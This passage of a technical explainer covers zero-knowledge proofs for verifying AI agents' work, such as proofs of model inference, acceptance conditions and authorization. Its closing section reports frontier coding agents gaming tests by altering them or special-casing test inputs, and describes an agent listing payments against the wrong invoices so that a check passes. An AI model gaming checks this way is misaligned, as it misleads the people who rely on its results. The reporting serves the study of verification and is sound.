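Other steps don't reduce easily to addition and multiplication. Softmax, which turns a model's raw scores into probabilities, needs exponentials. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) stores the answers in a table of 65,536 entries, and the prover shows that each input-output pair it used appears in the table.

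A small example shows one way to prove this. Suppose the table contains 2, 4 and 7, and the computation looked up 4, 4 and 7. The borrower states that it used the entries zero, two and one times, and the lender checks at a random point α that

(α − 4)(α − 4)(α − 7) = (α − 2)⁰(α − 4)²(α − 7)¹.

If the borrower had used a 5, the left side would contain the factor (α − 5), which the right side could not contain, so the two sides would differ at almost every α. For softmax, a random weight first combines each input with its output into one number.

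In Wang's system, each lookup requires one equation, and the average error in the softmax probabilities is about 0.000007. Language models normally use floating-point numbers, which involve rounding, but field arithmetic is exact, so Wang's proofs cover a fixed-point version of the model. *Sum-check protocol for approximate computations*, by Bitan, DeStefano and colleagues, extends sum-check to sums that are only approximately right.

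### Commitments and hashed challenges

In the last step of the sum-check, the lender needs g(20, 11) but doesn't have the batch counts to compute it. The borrower therefore starts by sending a polynomial commitment to g. After the challenges, it reveals that g(20, 11) is 26 and proves that the committed polynomial has this value at that point. If the borrower could choose g after seeing the challenges, it could design one that passes with a total of 22.

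The proof must also connect the committed data to the Merkle root k, which requires many equations with an ordinary hash function. According to Wang, one SHA-256 hash inside a proof takes about 25,000 equations. Rebuilding the tree over 10,000 invoices takes about 20,000 hashes, or roughly 500 million equations. The two sides could avoid most of these equations by agreeing at the start to use a polynomial commitment instead of k.

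The lender's only messages are random numbers, so a hash function can supply them. In this method, the Fiat–Shamir transformation, the borrower calculates

r₁ = H(statement, commitment, first message),

r₂ = H(statement, commitment, first message, second message),

and uses r₁ and r₂ as the challenges. It can't know r₁ until it has settled on its first message. The result is a single file that anyone can check, even an insurer that doesn't trust the lender.

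Hashing also lets a dishonest borrower test false proofs in private. A failed attempt would expose it in a live exchange, but with hashed challenges it can keep changing its messages until it gets challenges that let a false proof pass. In the field of 97 numbers, this would take about 49 attempts on average. Dao, DeStefano and colleagues (2026) say in *Speeding Up Sum-Check Proving* that non-interactive proofs need a field of at least 128 bits.

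### Keeping the invoices private

Sum-check on its own does not keep the data private. From the message 7X + 10, the lender learns that the first two batches contain 10 overdue invoices and the last two contain 17. The second message reveals more. If every batch holds at least 27 invoices, there are 4,060 ways for four counts to add up to 27, but only three fit both messages: 5, 5, 7 and 10; 2, 8, 9 and 8; and 8, 2, 5 and 12.

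Short proofs reveal less than the full data but can still leak some of it. a16z crypto's *Putting the zk in zkVM* warns that most systems with "zk" in their name are not zero-knowledge unless users add a computationally intensive step called wrapping, which uses a second, zero-knowledge system to prove that the first proof is valid.

The company's own system, Jolt, used to leak information through its sum-check messages. The prover now sends commitments to those messages and proves that the hidden values would pass the verifier's checks. The prover mixes these values with a random solution to the same equations, so the mixture reveals nothing about the real values. This adds about 3 kilobytes to the proof and almost no proving time.

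Succinct, which develops a rival system called SP1, has a method for hash-based proofs that adds about 3% to the prover's work. Dalal's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that the company used Anthropic's Claude to turn the method's 30 pages of mathematics into computer-checked proofs. This exposed an error in the method's paper, which had claimed perfect secrecy for a protocol that allows a tiny statistical leak.

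### Circuits and virtual machines

A developer can write a circuit, a fixed network of additions and multiplications, for one particular computation. *zkStruDul* (2025) explains that because the network is fixed, a loop that might run 1,000 times takes as much work as 1,000 repetitions, even if it stops after ten. On one CPU, proving Wang's circuit for the feed-forward part of a GPT-2-sized layer took about 6.3 seconds, excluding set-up, and checking the proof took 22 milliseconds.

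A zero-knowledge virtual machine, or zkVM, uses a circuit that represents a whole processor, so it can prove any program compiled for that processor. Wen, Ke and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Semantic Gaps in Zero-Knowledge Virtual Machines via Obligation-Targeted Semantic Fuzzing*, describe the steps. The machine runs the program and records every instruction in a table, equations check each row, and the prover produces a short proof that all of them hold. To add two 32-bit numbers a and b, for instance, the equation is

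a + b = s + 2³²c,

where s is the 32-bit result and c is a carry of 0 or 1.

The borrower could keep its script in an ordinary programming language, but proving a run takes far more computation than the run itself. a16z crypto's *Entering the era of lattice SNARKs* reports an overhead of roughly 10,000 times for the newest version of Jolt. On a laptop, Jolt proves over 2 million processor cycles a second, or over 10 million with the graphics chip. If the matching script took 100 million cycles, a proof without the graphics chip would take at most 50 seconds and need about 20 gigabytes of memory. This version doesn't yet offer zero knowledge. The older version does, but would take up to 100 seconds.

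A dedicated circuit does not always require less computation. *Jolt gets a 6× speedup*, by a16z crypto, reports that Jolt needs under 800 field multiplications per processor cycle, while Plonk, an older proof system, needs at least 800 per gate. The company has an interest in this comparison, but *A Unified Framework for Contract-Validated Benchmarking of Zero-Knowledge Proving Systems* (Hulek, Peresini and Homoliak, 2026) also found no type of system that was best on every measure. In its tests, zkVMs were more flexible but had larger proofs and used more memory.

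The equations can also contain mistakes. One zkVM, OpenVM, split a 12-bit constant into two parts, so that 4,095 became 255 + 15 × 256, but didn't check that the second part was below 16. A dishonest prover could replace the 15 with 31, calculate with 8,191 instead, and still produce a valid proof. Wen and colleagues built a tool that found 14 unknown bugs in six zkVMs, all since fixed. Succinct has tried to rule out such errors in SP1 by formally verifying the equations for all 62 processor instructions, according to its *SP1 Hypercube Is Now Live on Mainnet*. Tan and colleagues report that Payy, a payment protocol, lost about $1.9 million in September 2026 to a forged withdrawal that exploited a bug in the underlying proof system, although Payy's own circuit was correct.

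The compiler is another weak point, because a zkVM proves that the compiled program ran, not the source code that the lender read. Tan and colleagues asked a language-model agent to write harmless-looking changes that would trigger known compiler bugs. It succeeded in 11 of 20 projects, at about $40 per project. In one case, an image editor would have produced a valid proof that an unchanged photo had been darkened. The researchers found no sign that existing programs triggered the bugs by accident. The lender should still choose the compiler version and build the program itself, as it would for a hardware attestation.

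### Trusted setups and hash functions

Some proof systems, including the widely used Groth16, depend on public parameters that someone calculates from a secret random number. Anyone who knows the number can forge proofs. Projects therefore often generate it jointly, so that a forger would need the help of every participant. The lender could run the setup alone, since it has no reason to help the borrower cheat, but an insurer could not rely on the proofs, because the lender could forge them. The borrower would also have to check the parameters, because proofs made with malformed ones might reveal its invoices.

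Systems based on hash functions need no secret, and no known quantum attack breaks them. But a16z crypto notes that many use newer hash functions, such as Poseidon, which take less computation to prove but have been studied less thoroughly than SHA-256. Some systems have also relied on unproved mathematical conjectures, and several of the strongest turned out to be false. Succinct says that SP1 Hypercube no longer relies on such conjectures. Large computations can also reduce security, and a proof of a billion steps over a 128-bit field can lose about 30 bits. a16z crypto is promoting a rival approach based on lattices, but a lender can check each of these points in a system's documentation.

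| Foundation | Trusted setup | Known quantum attack | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elliptic-curve pairings, as in Groth16 | Yes | Yes | Under 1 KB |
| Discrete logarithms, as in NanoZK | No | Yes | About 3.5 KB for each part of a layer |
| Hash functions | No | No | About 200 to 600 KB or more for a zkVM |
| Lattices, as in the newest Jolt | No | No | Under 100 KB |

Quantum attacks matter less for the invoice job than the table might suggest. A future quantum computer could forge new proofs, but it could not change one the lender had already received and checked.

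## Proving which model produced an output

A zero-knowledge proof can cover a run of a language model, not only a run of the matching script. The lender would then know which model read the 400 unclear invoices, which a web proof cannot show. But a model does far more arithmetic than a script, and for years researchers could prove runs of only small models in a reasonable time. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, an open-source prototype that handles a model with 400 billion parameters.

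### Weights, prompt and reply

The model provider normally has to make the proof, because only it has the weights. It first publishes a commitment to them,

c = Commit(W, r),

where W is the weights and r is a random string. For each reply it then proves the statement

"I know W and r for which c = Commit(W, r) and M(W, x) = y."

Here x is the prompt, y is the reply, and M is the model's architecture, including its rules for rounding numbers and choosing words. In the usual protocol, as *zkComposer* (2026) describes it, the server returns the proof with the reply.

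A provider that substitutes a smaller or compressed model cannot make a valid proof under this commitment. But c is only a string of bytes, so someone has to connect it to a named model. If the weights are public, the provider can reveal r and anyone can recompute c. If they are secret, the lender can rely on an independent laboratory that tested the model and received a proof with each answer. When those proofs use the same c as the replies in the invoice job, the laboratory tested the model that read the invoices. Outside evaluators currently cannot confirm such a match, as Pogorelec (2026) points out in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*.

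These zero-knowledge proofs protect the provider's weights but not the borrower's invoices. The lender needs each prompt and reply to check the proof, and the 400 prompts contain customers' names and payments. The borrower could keep the prompts private by also proving that it holds valid proofs for 400 committed prompts, but that would itself be a large computation. An easier option would be for an auditor trusted by both sides to check the proofs and tell the lender the result.

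### Large matrices and functions that are not polynomials

For each token (a word or part of a word), a language model does roughly one multiplication per active weight. A model with 17 billion active weights therefore does about 17 trillion multiplications to process 1,024 tokens. Sum-check spares the verifier most of this work, but the prover still has to do all of it, and has to do it in a finite field. GPU makers design their chips for the low-precision numbers that models normally use.

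Softmax is not the only step that is hard to express as additions and multiplications. Normalisation divides by a square root, and many models use an activation function called SiLU:

SiLU(x) = x / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

*Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025), which adapts a DeepSeek model for proving, covers all three. Lookup tables like NanoZK's can supply a function's values, but only if the function has one small input. A table for two 16-bit inputs would need more than four billion rows. Softmax depends on many inputs, so a prover looks up each exponential separately, adds them, and proves the division.

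### Rounding and random choices

Floating-point numbers keep a fixed number of significant digits, so the order of additions can change the result. If a machine keeps three digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. A GPU may change the order of its additions depending on how many customers' requests it is processing together. The same prompt can therefore produce slightly different numbers on different occasions, although a proof requires a single correct answer.

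Designers therefore convert the model to integers. Suppose each weight is rounded to a whole number of hundredths, and each value it multiplies is rounded to a whole number of tenths. A weight of 0.137 becomes 14 and a value of 2.46 becomes 25. Their product is 350 thousandths, or 0.35, while the exact answer is about 0.337. Real systems keep such errors small by choosing the units carefully, often separately for each small group of weights.

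The products also grow from layer to layer, so the model has to shrink them again. To divide 350 by 16 and drop the remainder, the prover supplies 21 and 14, and the proof shows that

350 = 16 × 21 + 14 and 0 ≤ 14 < 16.

Without the second condition, a dishonest prover could claim that the answer is 20 with a remainder of 30.

The resulting proof covers the integer version of the model. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang) objects that earlier systems proved such substitutes instead of the arithmetic GPUs perform. A provider can remove the mismatch by serving the integer version. If it serves the ordinary version and proves the integer one, an honest reply can fail the check. This could happen when two tokens have almost the same score and rounding decides which is higher.

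Random choices are a separate obstacle. A model gives every possible next token a probability, and many services draw one at random. Suppose "paid" has a probability of 60%, "unpaid" 30% and "unclear" 10%. A provider that prefers "unpaid" can say that the draw came out that way, and the customer cannot show otherwise. The two sides can prevent this by fixing the random numbers:

uₜ = H(s ‖ n ‖ t),

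where s is a secret to which the provider has already committed, n is a number that the customer then sends, and t is the token's position. They scale the result to lie between 0 and 1. If uₜ is 0.72, the token has to be "unpaid", whose range runs from 0.6 to 0.9. The proof must then cover the hash and the probabilities too.

A simpler option is to agree that the model always picks the top-scoring token, so the proof only has to show that no other token scored higher. Always picking the top token makes some kinds of writing repetitive, but it suits checking whether an invoice is paid.

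### From 13 billion parameters to 400 billion

Early systems proved the outputs of image classifiers with millions of parameters. According to *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), zkLLM was the first to do this for a language model with 13 billion parameters. University of Waterloo's *Zero-knowledge Deep Learning* attributes this to two new techniques. One is for looking up non-polynomial functions, and the other is for attention, the part of a model that relates each token to earlier ones. zkLLM also runs on GPUs.

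*DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by researchers at the company Lagrange Labs, proves every token that the model generates. It reached 1,855 tokens a minute by spreading the work over several machines. The table gives the lower rates it reached without spreading the work.

| System | Model | Proving | Conditions and checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM, 2024 | 13 billion parameters | Under 15 minutes for 2,048 tokens | GPU |
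| zkPyTorch, 2025 | Llama-3, 8 billion | 150 seconds per token | One processor core |
| NanoZK, 2026 | Feed-forward part of one GPT-2-sized layer | 6.3 seconds | One CPU; 22 milliseconds to check |
| DeepProve, 2026 | GPT-2 | 174 tokens a minute | 1 to 3.7 seconds to check, across both models |
| DeepProve, 2026 | Gemma 3 | 86 tokens a minute | As above |
| VerInf | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens | One DGX Spark, a desktop machine; 17.7 hours to check |
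| Attestable, August 2026 | Gemma 4, 31 billion | 53 tokens a second | The company's own alpha figure; one H100 |
| FlashProve, November 2026 | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | About 110 tokens a second | One H100; 17 seconds to check |

The rates are not directly comparable because the hardware differs and FlashProve's rate includes prompt tokens, while DeepProve's includes only the tokens the model generated.

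NanoZK proves each layer of a model separately. Earlier systems typically build one proof for the whole model, according to *zkComposer*, which also breaks the work up. Separate proofs let a provider spread the layers over many machines, but they have to show that each layer started from exactly the numbers the previous one produced, or the provider could change them in between. The survey *Verifiable AI Inference* (dcolley, 2026) reports that at a depth of 128, NanoZK's proofs are about a seventieth of the size of those from EZKL, another proving tool.

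Attestable's figure warrants some caution. The company has released nothing that outsiders could run to repeat the test. It announced $20 million in funding in August 2026 and wrote that practical zero-knowledge proofs had been thought impossible until it solved the problem. noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* lists two limits that Attestable calls temporary: a window of 16,000 tokens and the conversion of matrix multiplications to integers. The speed is still plausible. If Gemma uses all its parameters for every token, 53 tokens a second is about 1.6 trillion parameter multiplications a second, close to FlashProve's 1.9 trillion on the same kind of GPU.

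In September 2026, *Beyond Training* still classed proofs of inference as needing research and development. None of the four vendors it examined sold them, and it cited demonstrations only on small models. FlashProve has made the point about model size out of date. The other objection, that proving is far too resource-intensive for everyday service, still holds.

### How FlashProve proves a reply

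Anthropic's Frontier Red Team built FlashProve with researchers at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包* (孙, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes how it works. The provider first encodes the weights and commits to them, which takes about 39 minutes on one H100 and produces about 2 gigabytes of files to store. According to Pogorelec, one commitment covers roughly 16 million requests. A customer downloads about 6.5 megabytes once, then one proof per request.

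For each request, the prover repeats the model's computation on the prompt and the reply. It records the matrix products, the rounding and the other functions, and proves that the record uses the committed weights and follows the agreed rules. The proof hides the weights and all the intermediate numbers, but not the architecture. One proof involves about 2,000 sum-checks (杨, 2026, *Anthropic 开源 FlashProve 系统*), and its security depends on the BLAKE2 hash function.

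The choice of model helped a great deal. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick uses only about 17 billion of its 400 billion parameters for any token because it is a mixture of experts. In certain layers, a small component called the router picks one of 128 blocks of weights, called experts, to process each token. One further expert processes every token.

FlashProve records only the experts that ran, so the work of proving grows with the 17 billion weights used rather than the full 400 billion. A model of the same total size that used all its weights every time would need over 20 times as many multiplications. The proof also shows that the router picked the right expert, without revealing which one. Without this check, a provider could send every token to whichever expert gave the answer it wanted.

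The full weights take up about 232 gigabytes, nearly three times the memory of an 80-gigabyte GPU. FlashProve keeps them in the host computer's memory and loads them onto the GPU in segments, so it can run on one such GPU with about 290 gigabytes of host memory.

### Proving in batches afterwards

A model generates its reply one token at a time because each token depends on the ones before it. Once the reply is complete, the prover has all the tokens and can process them together, much as a model processes a prompt. FlashProve therefore lets the provider send the reply immediately and generate the proof later on separate hardware.

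Waiting also lets the prover combine requests from different customers. The requests in a batch share the queries that check the weight commitment, and the GPU can work on several proofs at once. One request takes about 58 seconds alone, while 24 together take about 223 seconds, or just over nine seconds each. Larger batches increase throughput only slightly. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports 111 tokens a second for a batch of 24 and 123 for a batch of 64. According to the project's guide, batches of 64 are unreliable on 80-gigabyte cards.

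The disadvantage is that a false reply can do harm before its proof fails. If an intruder changes an answer on the server, the customer may act on it several minutes before finding out, and the proof can't undo any leak of information in the reply. An agent that can make payments should hold each payment until the proof arrives. The lender in the invoice job can easily wait for the proof before acting.

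Proving a batch of 24 requests took about 72 times as much GPU time as vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, needed to read the same requests, and about 94 times as much as vLLM needed at its highest tested load. vLLM ran an 8-bit version of Maverick on eight H100s. The comparison covered only prefill, the stage in which a model reads text. Generating text takes more GPU time per token than reading it, so the ratio would probably be lower for a job with long replies.

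If the 400 invoice questions are all short, they would fit into 17 batches, which one H100 could prove in a little over an hour. At 18.78 megabytes each, the proofs would total about 7.5 gigabytes. Checking them one at a time, with 24 processor threads working on each, would take 17 seconds per proof, or nearly two hours in total. A single thread can check a proof in 21 seconds, so the lender should check 24 proofs at once, one per thread. With enough memory, that would take about six minutes.

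A hosted provider would have to agree to all this, whereas a web proof works without the provider's cooperation. If the model's weights are public, the borrower could run both the model and the prover on its own machine.

### The tokens that one proof certifies

In the main test, each request was a window of 1,024 tokens, and the figure of 110 tokens a second counts all of them. Each proof certified only one output token, the one immediately after the prompt, as the committed model's top-scoring choice, so the test certified 24 output tokens in 223 seconds.

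Suppose the model's reply about invoice 4,112 is "The second payment has not arrived." A proof from the main test would certify only "The", so the provider could have changed everything after it. If the prompt tells the model to answer with a single word, and the tokenizer does not split that word, one certified token covers the whole answer. However, the model then cannot reason in writing before it answers, which may make it less accurate.

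The researchers also tested proofs that check every token of the reply, and the proving time did not measurably change. This is probably because the prover has to calculate the model's scores at every position anyway, so the only extra work is comparing them with the tokens in the reply. Counting only reply tokens, the rate was about 39 a second, which would be roughly 360 per request in batches of 24. The reply-token rate is more useful for judging how much of an agent's writing FlashProve can certify, and the lender should insist on proofs that check every token.

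### Limits for long agent jobs

FlashProve accepts at most 1,024 tokens, or about 750 English words, for the prompt and reply combined. An agent that resends the whole conversation at every step would exceed this limit in its third round, assuming about four bytes per token and the 500-byte prompts and one-kilobyte replies that Grigor and colleagues used to time web proofs.

Splitting a long conversation into windows does not solve the problem. A token late in the job depends on everything before it, but a proof over the last 1,024 tokens would cover a run in which the model received only those tokens. The agent could summarise its earlier work, but the summary is also a model output that needs a proof, and the text it summarises must fit in the window too.

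Attention compares each token with all the earlier ones, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the window's length. A conversation of 100,000 tokens is about 98 times as long as FlashProve's window but needs about 9,500 times as many comparisons.

One use Anthropic proposes is for a developer to prove, before releasing a software patch, that a particular model had used at least a million tokens to look for a vulnerability and found none. At 39 reply tokens a second, one H100 would need about seven hours to prove a million tokens of output. But because of the limit, those tokens would come from thousands of separate short attempts. A skilled search reads many files and follows up earlier findings, so these attempts would be weak evidence that the patch is safe.

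The arithmetic also restricts which version of the model a provider can serve. The researchers took Maverick weights that someone else had already compressed to 4 bits and converted the model to integers. A provider that serves an 8-bit version cannot use those proofs for its replies, because the two versions may choose different tokens. This matters most in long jobs, because once one token differs, the model continues from different text and an agent may call a different tool.

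The tests also used the top-scoring token at each position checked. A job that depends on random draws, such as asking for 20 different ideas and keeping the best, would also need proofs of those draws. The invoice job, unlike a coding agent that works for hours on one problem, avoids nearly all these limits because its 400 questions are short and independent.

### What the Lean proofs cover

FlashProve uses Lean, a language in which a computer checks mathematical proofs, to prove completeness, soundness and zero knowledge for its protocol. According to 杨, the Lean proofs make up 95.2% of the repository, close to 400 megabytes. 杨 also says that Anthropic's model Claude did most of the work on the project, including its 114-page protocol paper.

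The release contains a C++ verifier that is fast enough for everyday use and a slower one written in Lean. Lean guarantees that this slower verifier accepts only statements covered by the soundness theorem. The two verifiers agreed on every test proof. But someone looking for a fault in the C++ verifier would try proofs outside the test set, so a lender with a lot of money at stake could run the Lean verifier as well.

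The guarantee does not cover the whole system. Pogorelec explains that FlashProve exists as a paper, a protocol in Lean and running code. Anthropic does not promise that the three match. People have to read the Lean statements and compare the versions themselves, and the repository includes a visual guide to help. Lean can confirm that a theorem follows from its definitions, but if those definitions contained the wrong rounding rule, the theorem would be correctly proved but describe a slightly different model. Dalal, who also worked on FlashProve, presented Succinct's earlier Lean proofs as strong evidence that the theorems follow from their stated assumptions, but not as a substitute for peer review.

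Nobody has formally checked the prover. The provider bears most of the resulting risk, since a mistake in the prover could make honest proofs fail or leak information about the weights that the provider meant to keep secret. The lender is less exposed because a faulty prover cannot make a sound verifier accept a false statement.

### Valid proofs of wrong answers

Suppose the provider has committed to the promised model, an independent laboratory has tested that model under the same commitment, and the lender has checked a proof for every token of all 400 replies.

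The model can still be wrong about an invoice. If the bank reports one payment of half the amount, the model may read this as settling the debt and answer "paid". The proof would still be valid, because it shows only that these weights produce that answer when given this prompt.

The prompt matters as much as the weights, and the borrower writes it. The borrower could add a line telling the model to treat part payments as full ones, and the proof would still be valid because the model did process the prompt named in it. A lender or auditor who reads the prompts may notice the added line.

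The 400 proofs also don't cover the other 9,600 invoices or show whether the borrower's script added up the model's answers correctly. A separate proof of the script could do both. But if the model misread 15 unpaid invoices as paid, every proof would still pass, including the one for the script, and the lender would receive a count of 37 instead of 52.

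## Proving that the result meets an agreed condition

If the lender can check what the model produced, it doesn't need to know which model read the 400 unclear invoices. A language model may need several attempts to find the bank payment that settles an invoice with a garbled reference, but a few lines of ordinary code can check a proposed match. The borrower can therefore prove that the finished work passes an agreed test, called the acceptance condition, instead of proving how the agent did it. The proof only has to cover the checking program, which is usually far smaller than the agent or the model.

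### The invoice table as a checkable result

The agent has to hand over more than a number. It fills in a table with one row for each invoice, giving the customer, the amount, the invoice date and the bank payments that it believes settled the invoice. A second table holds the bank's payment records, which a web proof can tie to the bank. The borrower commits to both tables with Merkle roots, k for the invoices and b for the payments. The two sides also agree on a checking script, C:

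1. It recomputes both roots and stops if either one differs.
2. It stops if the same payment appears against two invoices.
3. It counts an invoice as paid only if the listed payments came from that customer and add up to the full amount.
4. It returns the number of unpaid invoices more than 90 days past their invoice date.

The borrower then proves the statement

"I know tables T and P for which root(T) = k, root(P) = b and C(T, P) = 37."

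The lender receives k, b, the number 37 and the proof, but no names or prices. If C runs in a zero-knowledge virtual machine and one of its checks fails, C stops without publishing an output, as Tan and colleagues explain. The borrower then cannot produce a proof of the expected result.

This catches the model's misreadings. If the model mistakes 15 half payments for full ones, the amounts don't add up, so C counts those invoices as unpaid and the result is 52. The check works the same way whether the agent used an expensive model, a cheap one or a human clerk. However, C cannot count an invoice that the borrower left out of the table.

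The proof also takes less computing. Even if C needed a billion processor cycles, the zero-knowledge version of Jolt could prove the run on a laptop in about 17 minutes. Proving the model's 400 replies with Anthropic's FlashProve would take a data-centre GPU over an hour and would not correct the misreadings.

### Certificates of validity

Gabbay proposes attaching a proof of this kind to an agent's important actions before they take effect. Someone writes the condition as a logical formula, or predicate, and a compiler translates it into polynomial equations. The agent, or a program working for it, proves that its private data satisfy the equations. The receiving system rejects the action if the proof fails. The resulting certificate of validity has six parts:

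Cert = (policyID, action, pub, vk, paramsHash, π).

The first part identifies the predicate and the compiler version, and the second is the proposed action. The public data needed for the check are in pub, while vk and paramsHash identify the approved verification key and settings. The proof itself, π, shows that

there is a w for which R(pub, w) = 0,

where w is the private data and R is the relation that the compiler produced from the predicate and the action.

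In Gabbay's translation, zero means true and any positive number means false. An equality becomes a squared difference, "and" becomes addition, "or" becomes multiplication, and "for every row" becomes a sum over the rows. Suppose uᵢ is 1 if invoice i is unpaid, aᵢ is 1 if it is more than 90 days old, and oᵢ is 1 if the agent has put it on the overdue list. The rule that the list must not miss an overdue invoice is "for every i, uᵢ = 0 or aᵢ = 0 or oᵢ = 1", which becomes

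Σᵢ uᵢ² · aᵢ² · (oᵢ − 1)² = 0.

If the agent leaves fifteen overdue invoices off the list, each of them adds 1 and the sum is 15, so the certificate fails.

The private data may also have to include the steps that lead to a result. To certify that 2² = 4, Gabbay's example uses a table with entries for 2⁰ = 1, 2¹ = 2 and 2² = 4, in which each entry after the first points to the one before it. A table containing only the last entry fails the check, even though that entry is correct.

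The idea resembles proof-carrying code, which George Necula introduced in 1997. A programmer using proof-carrying code sends a program together with a proof that it meets the recipient's safety policy. Gabbay's certificates instead apply to single actions, so the agent can remain a black box. The certificates can also be short and keep data private. Gabbay reports no measurements and lists benchmarks as future work. Gabbay also stresses that a certificate doesn't show that the predicate was the right one.

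### Proofs of authorization

Some conditions concern whether an agent may act. Suppose the borrower's agent may pay suppliers up to a limit the borrower wants to keep secret from the payment service. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* describes a proof that a specific request satisfies a policy. The service receives the agent's identifier, hashes of the request and its context, the policy version, a one-time number and a time. The agent's secret key and attributes, such as its spending limit, remain private. A gateway checks the proof and rejects any one-time number it has already accepted.

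The prototype implements part of this design in a circuit with 531 constraints. On a desktop processor, making a proof took 0.35 seconds on average and checking it took 0.31 seconds, both including software startup. The 805-byte proof tied the authorization to one agent and one plan, but not to the context or to an explicit policy version. Changing the policy requires compiling a new circuit. Nobody has independently audited the existing circuit.

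The published equations also don't tie the private attributes to whoever issued them. An agent could, for example, enter a higher spending limit and still get a valid proof, unless the policy itself checks the finance director's signature on the limit.

As with a delegation chain, authorization doesn't show what the agent did afterward, and circumstances could change between approval and payment. The paper proposes addressing this with hardware attestation or execution receipts. o1Labs' *The Missing Layer in Agentic AI* suggests routing every important action through a checkpoint and proving that the checkpoint applied the policy. The company, which is building such a system, considers the cryptography worthwhile when an outsider needs convincing, the inputs are sensitive and several agents share the work. The invoice job meets the first two conditions, which seems enough to justify a proof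 that takes minutes.

### A code patch

A bug fix is harder to check than a table of invoices. Suppose a client will pay for one only if it passes tests that the agent has not seen. The formal condition is that the patched program gives the expected output on every test in a committed set. Whoever makes the proof needs both the patch and the tests, so the order of disclosure matters. The client first commits to the tests, then the agent commits to its patch, and then the client reveals the tests. This prevents the agent from adapting its patch to the tests and the client from substituting harder ones.

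A client that receives the patch can run the tests itself. A proof is useful when the developer wants to be paid before handing over the code, but it may take a long time. A test suite that keeps a 3-gigahertz processor core busy for one minute uses about 180 billion cycles. The newest version of Jolt proves 2 million cycles a second on a laptop, so the proof would take 25 hours, even without zero knowledge. Many test suites also need a network connection, a database or several threads, which a zero-knowledge virtual machine may not support. Running the tests in a TEE is more practical for most patches, and it can keep each side's files hidden from the other.

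### A machine-checked mathematical proof

Mathematics has the clearest acceptance condition: a proof checker such as Lean must accept the proof of the theorem, regardless of who or what wrote it. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (2026) describes using two AI provers to verify components of zero-knowledge systems, with Lean's small trusted core rechecking every proof they produced.

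If the client may read the proof, it can check it with Lean alone. Convincing the client without revealing the proof takes much more work. *zkPi* (Laufer, Ozdemir and Boneh, 2024) presented the first system that does this for Lean. Within 4.5 minutes per theorem, the system could handle 57.9% of the theorems in Lean's standard library but only 14.1% of those in mathlib, the main mathematical library. It supported only part of the Lean language.

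Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *microLean and macroLean*, ran an existing checker for the whole language inside a zero-knowledge virtual machine. They measured three very simple theorems:

| Theorem | Lean alone | Proof without zero knowledge | Proof with zero knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Not not not A" implies "not A" | 1.2 ms | 12 s | 15 min |
| n + 0 = 0 + n | 2.3 ms | 105 s | 19 min |
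| n + m = m + n | 2.6 ms | 120 s | 16 min |

A final step of fixed size takes up most of the time needed to produce a zero-knowledge proof, so a harder theorem would mainly lengthen the earlier step. The finished proof was about 4 kilobytes and took under 0.3 seconds to check. Running Lean is still faster, so the main reason to use a zero-knowledge proof is secrecy.

The checker can also be wrong. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2026) reports that an effort to verify Lean's checker exposed a soundness bug, which has since been fixed.

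### A research summary

A formal condition can cover only some properties of a research summary. A program can check that the summary stays within its length limit, that every quotation appears word for word in the cited document, and that every figure appears there too. Proving this while keeping the document secret takes a modest amount of computation. Hashing a 60,000-character paper with SHA-256 inside a proof would need about 23 million equations, roughly a twentieth as many as for the invoice tree.

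The summary could pass these checks and still be unfair or omit a study that contradicts it. o1Labs argues that nobody can cryptographically prove a judgment call.

### Passing the test without doing the task

The main objection to all these methods is that a result can meet the agreed condition and still be wrong. Even the invoice script allows this. Suppose a customer owes two invoices of $5,000, one 120 days old and the other 20 days old, and pays the newer one. The agent can list the payment against the older invoice. C accepts the match because the customer and the amount are right and the agent has used the payment only once, so the overdue count falls by one. If the agent does this fifteen times, the count falls from 52 to 37. The proof is still valid, and both tables contain only genuine invoices and payments.

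Coding agents find such loopholes without a dishonest operator telling them to. The ImpossibleBench benchmark changes programming tasks so that a correct solution cannot pass the tests. According to *Truthgate* (2026), frontier models often pass anyway, for example by altering the tests or writing special cases for the test inputs. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) describes 17 preregistered experiments with such tasks, involving 20,111 agents from six frontier models. The instructions forbade both tricks and told the agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task, so an honest agent could fail the faulty test or report it, but could not pass.

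A zero-knowledge proof can rule out altered tests, because the client knows the hash of the agreed ones. But a patch that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers still satisfies the condition, so the proof cannot rule it out.

The program that checks the condition can also contain mistakes. In March 2026, Google researchers published zero-knowledge proofs that they had found more efficient quantum circuits for attacking a common kind of cryptography, while keeping the circuits secret. Their checking program ran each circuit on 9,024 random inputs and counted its operations. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) describes how the security company exploited flaws in that program to make a valid proof of a better result without having a better circuit. The proof system worked correctly, but the flaws in the checking program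 let the company report zero uses of one resource-intensive operation, while Google's circuits needed at least 2.1 million. Google has fixed the program, and its scientific claims still stand.

The secrecy didn't last long either. *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (Gidney, 2026) recounts that a researcher in France published similar circuits two months later, using ideas from the Google team's earlier papers. Gidney, who found the original improvement, now favours open publication, partly because announcing that a secret solution exists encourages others to look for it. An agent developer selling a secret result would face the same problem.

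### Hidden tests and fuller specifications

Hidden tests make it harder to tailor a patch to the expected answers, but they can miss rare faults. A program that is wrong on 0.1% of inputs has about a 1 in 8,000 chance of passing 9,024 random tests, while one that is wrong on 0.01% has a 41% chance. Hidden tests also lose their value if an agent can submit repeatedly, because each result reveals something about the tests.

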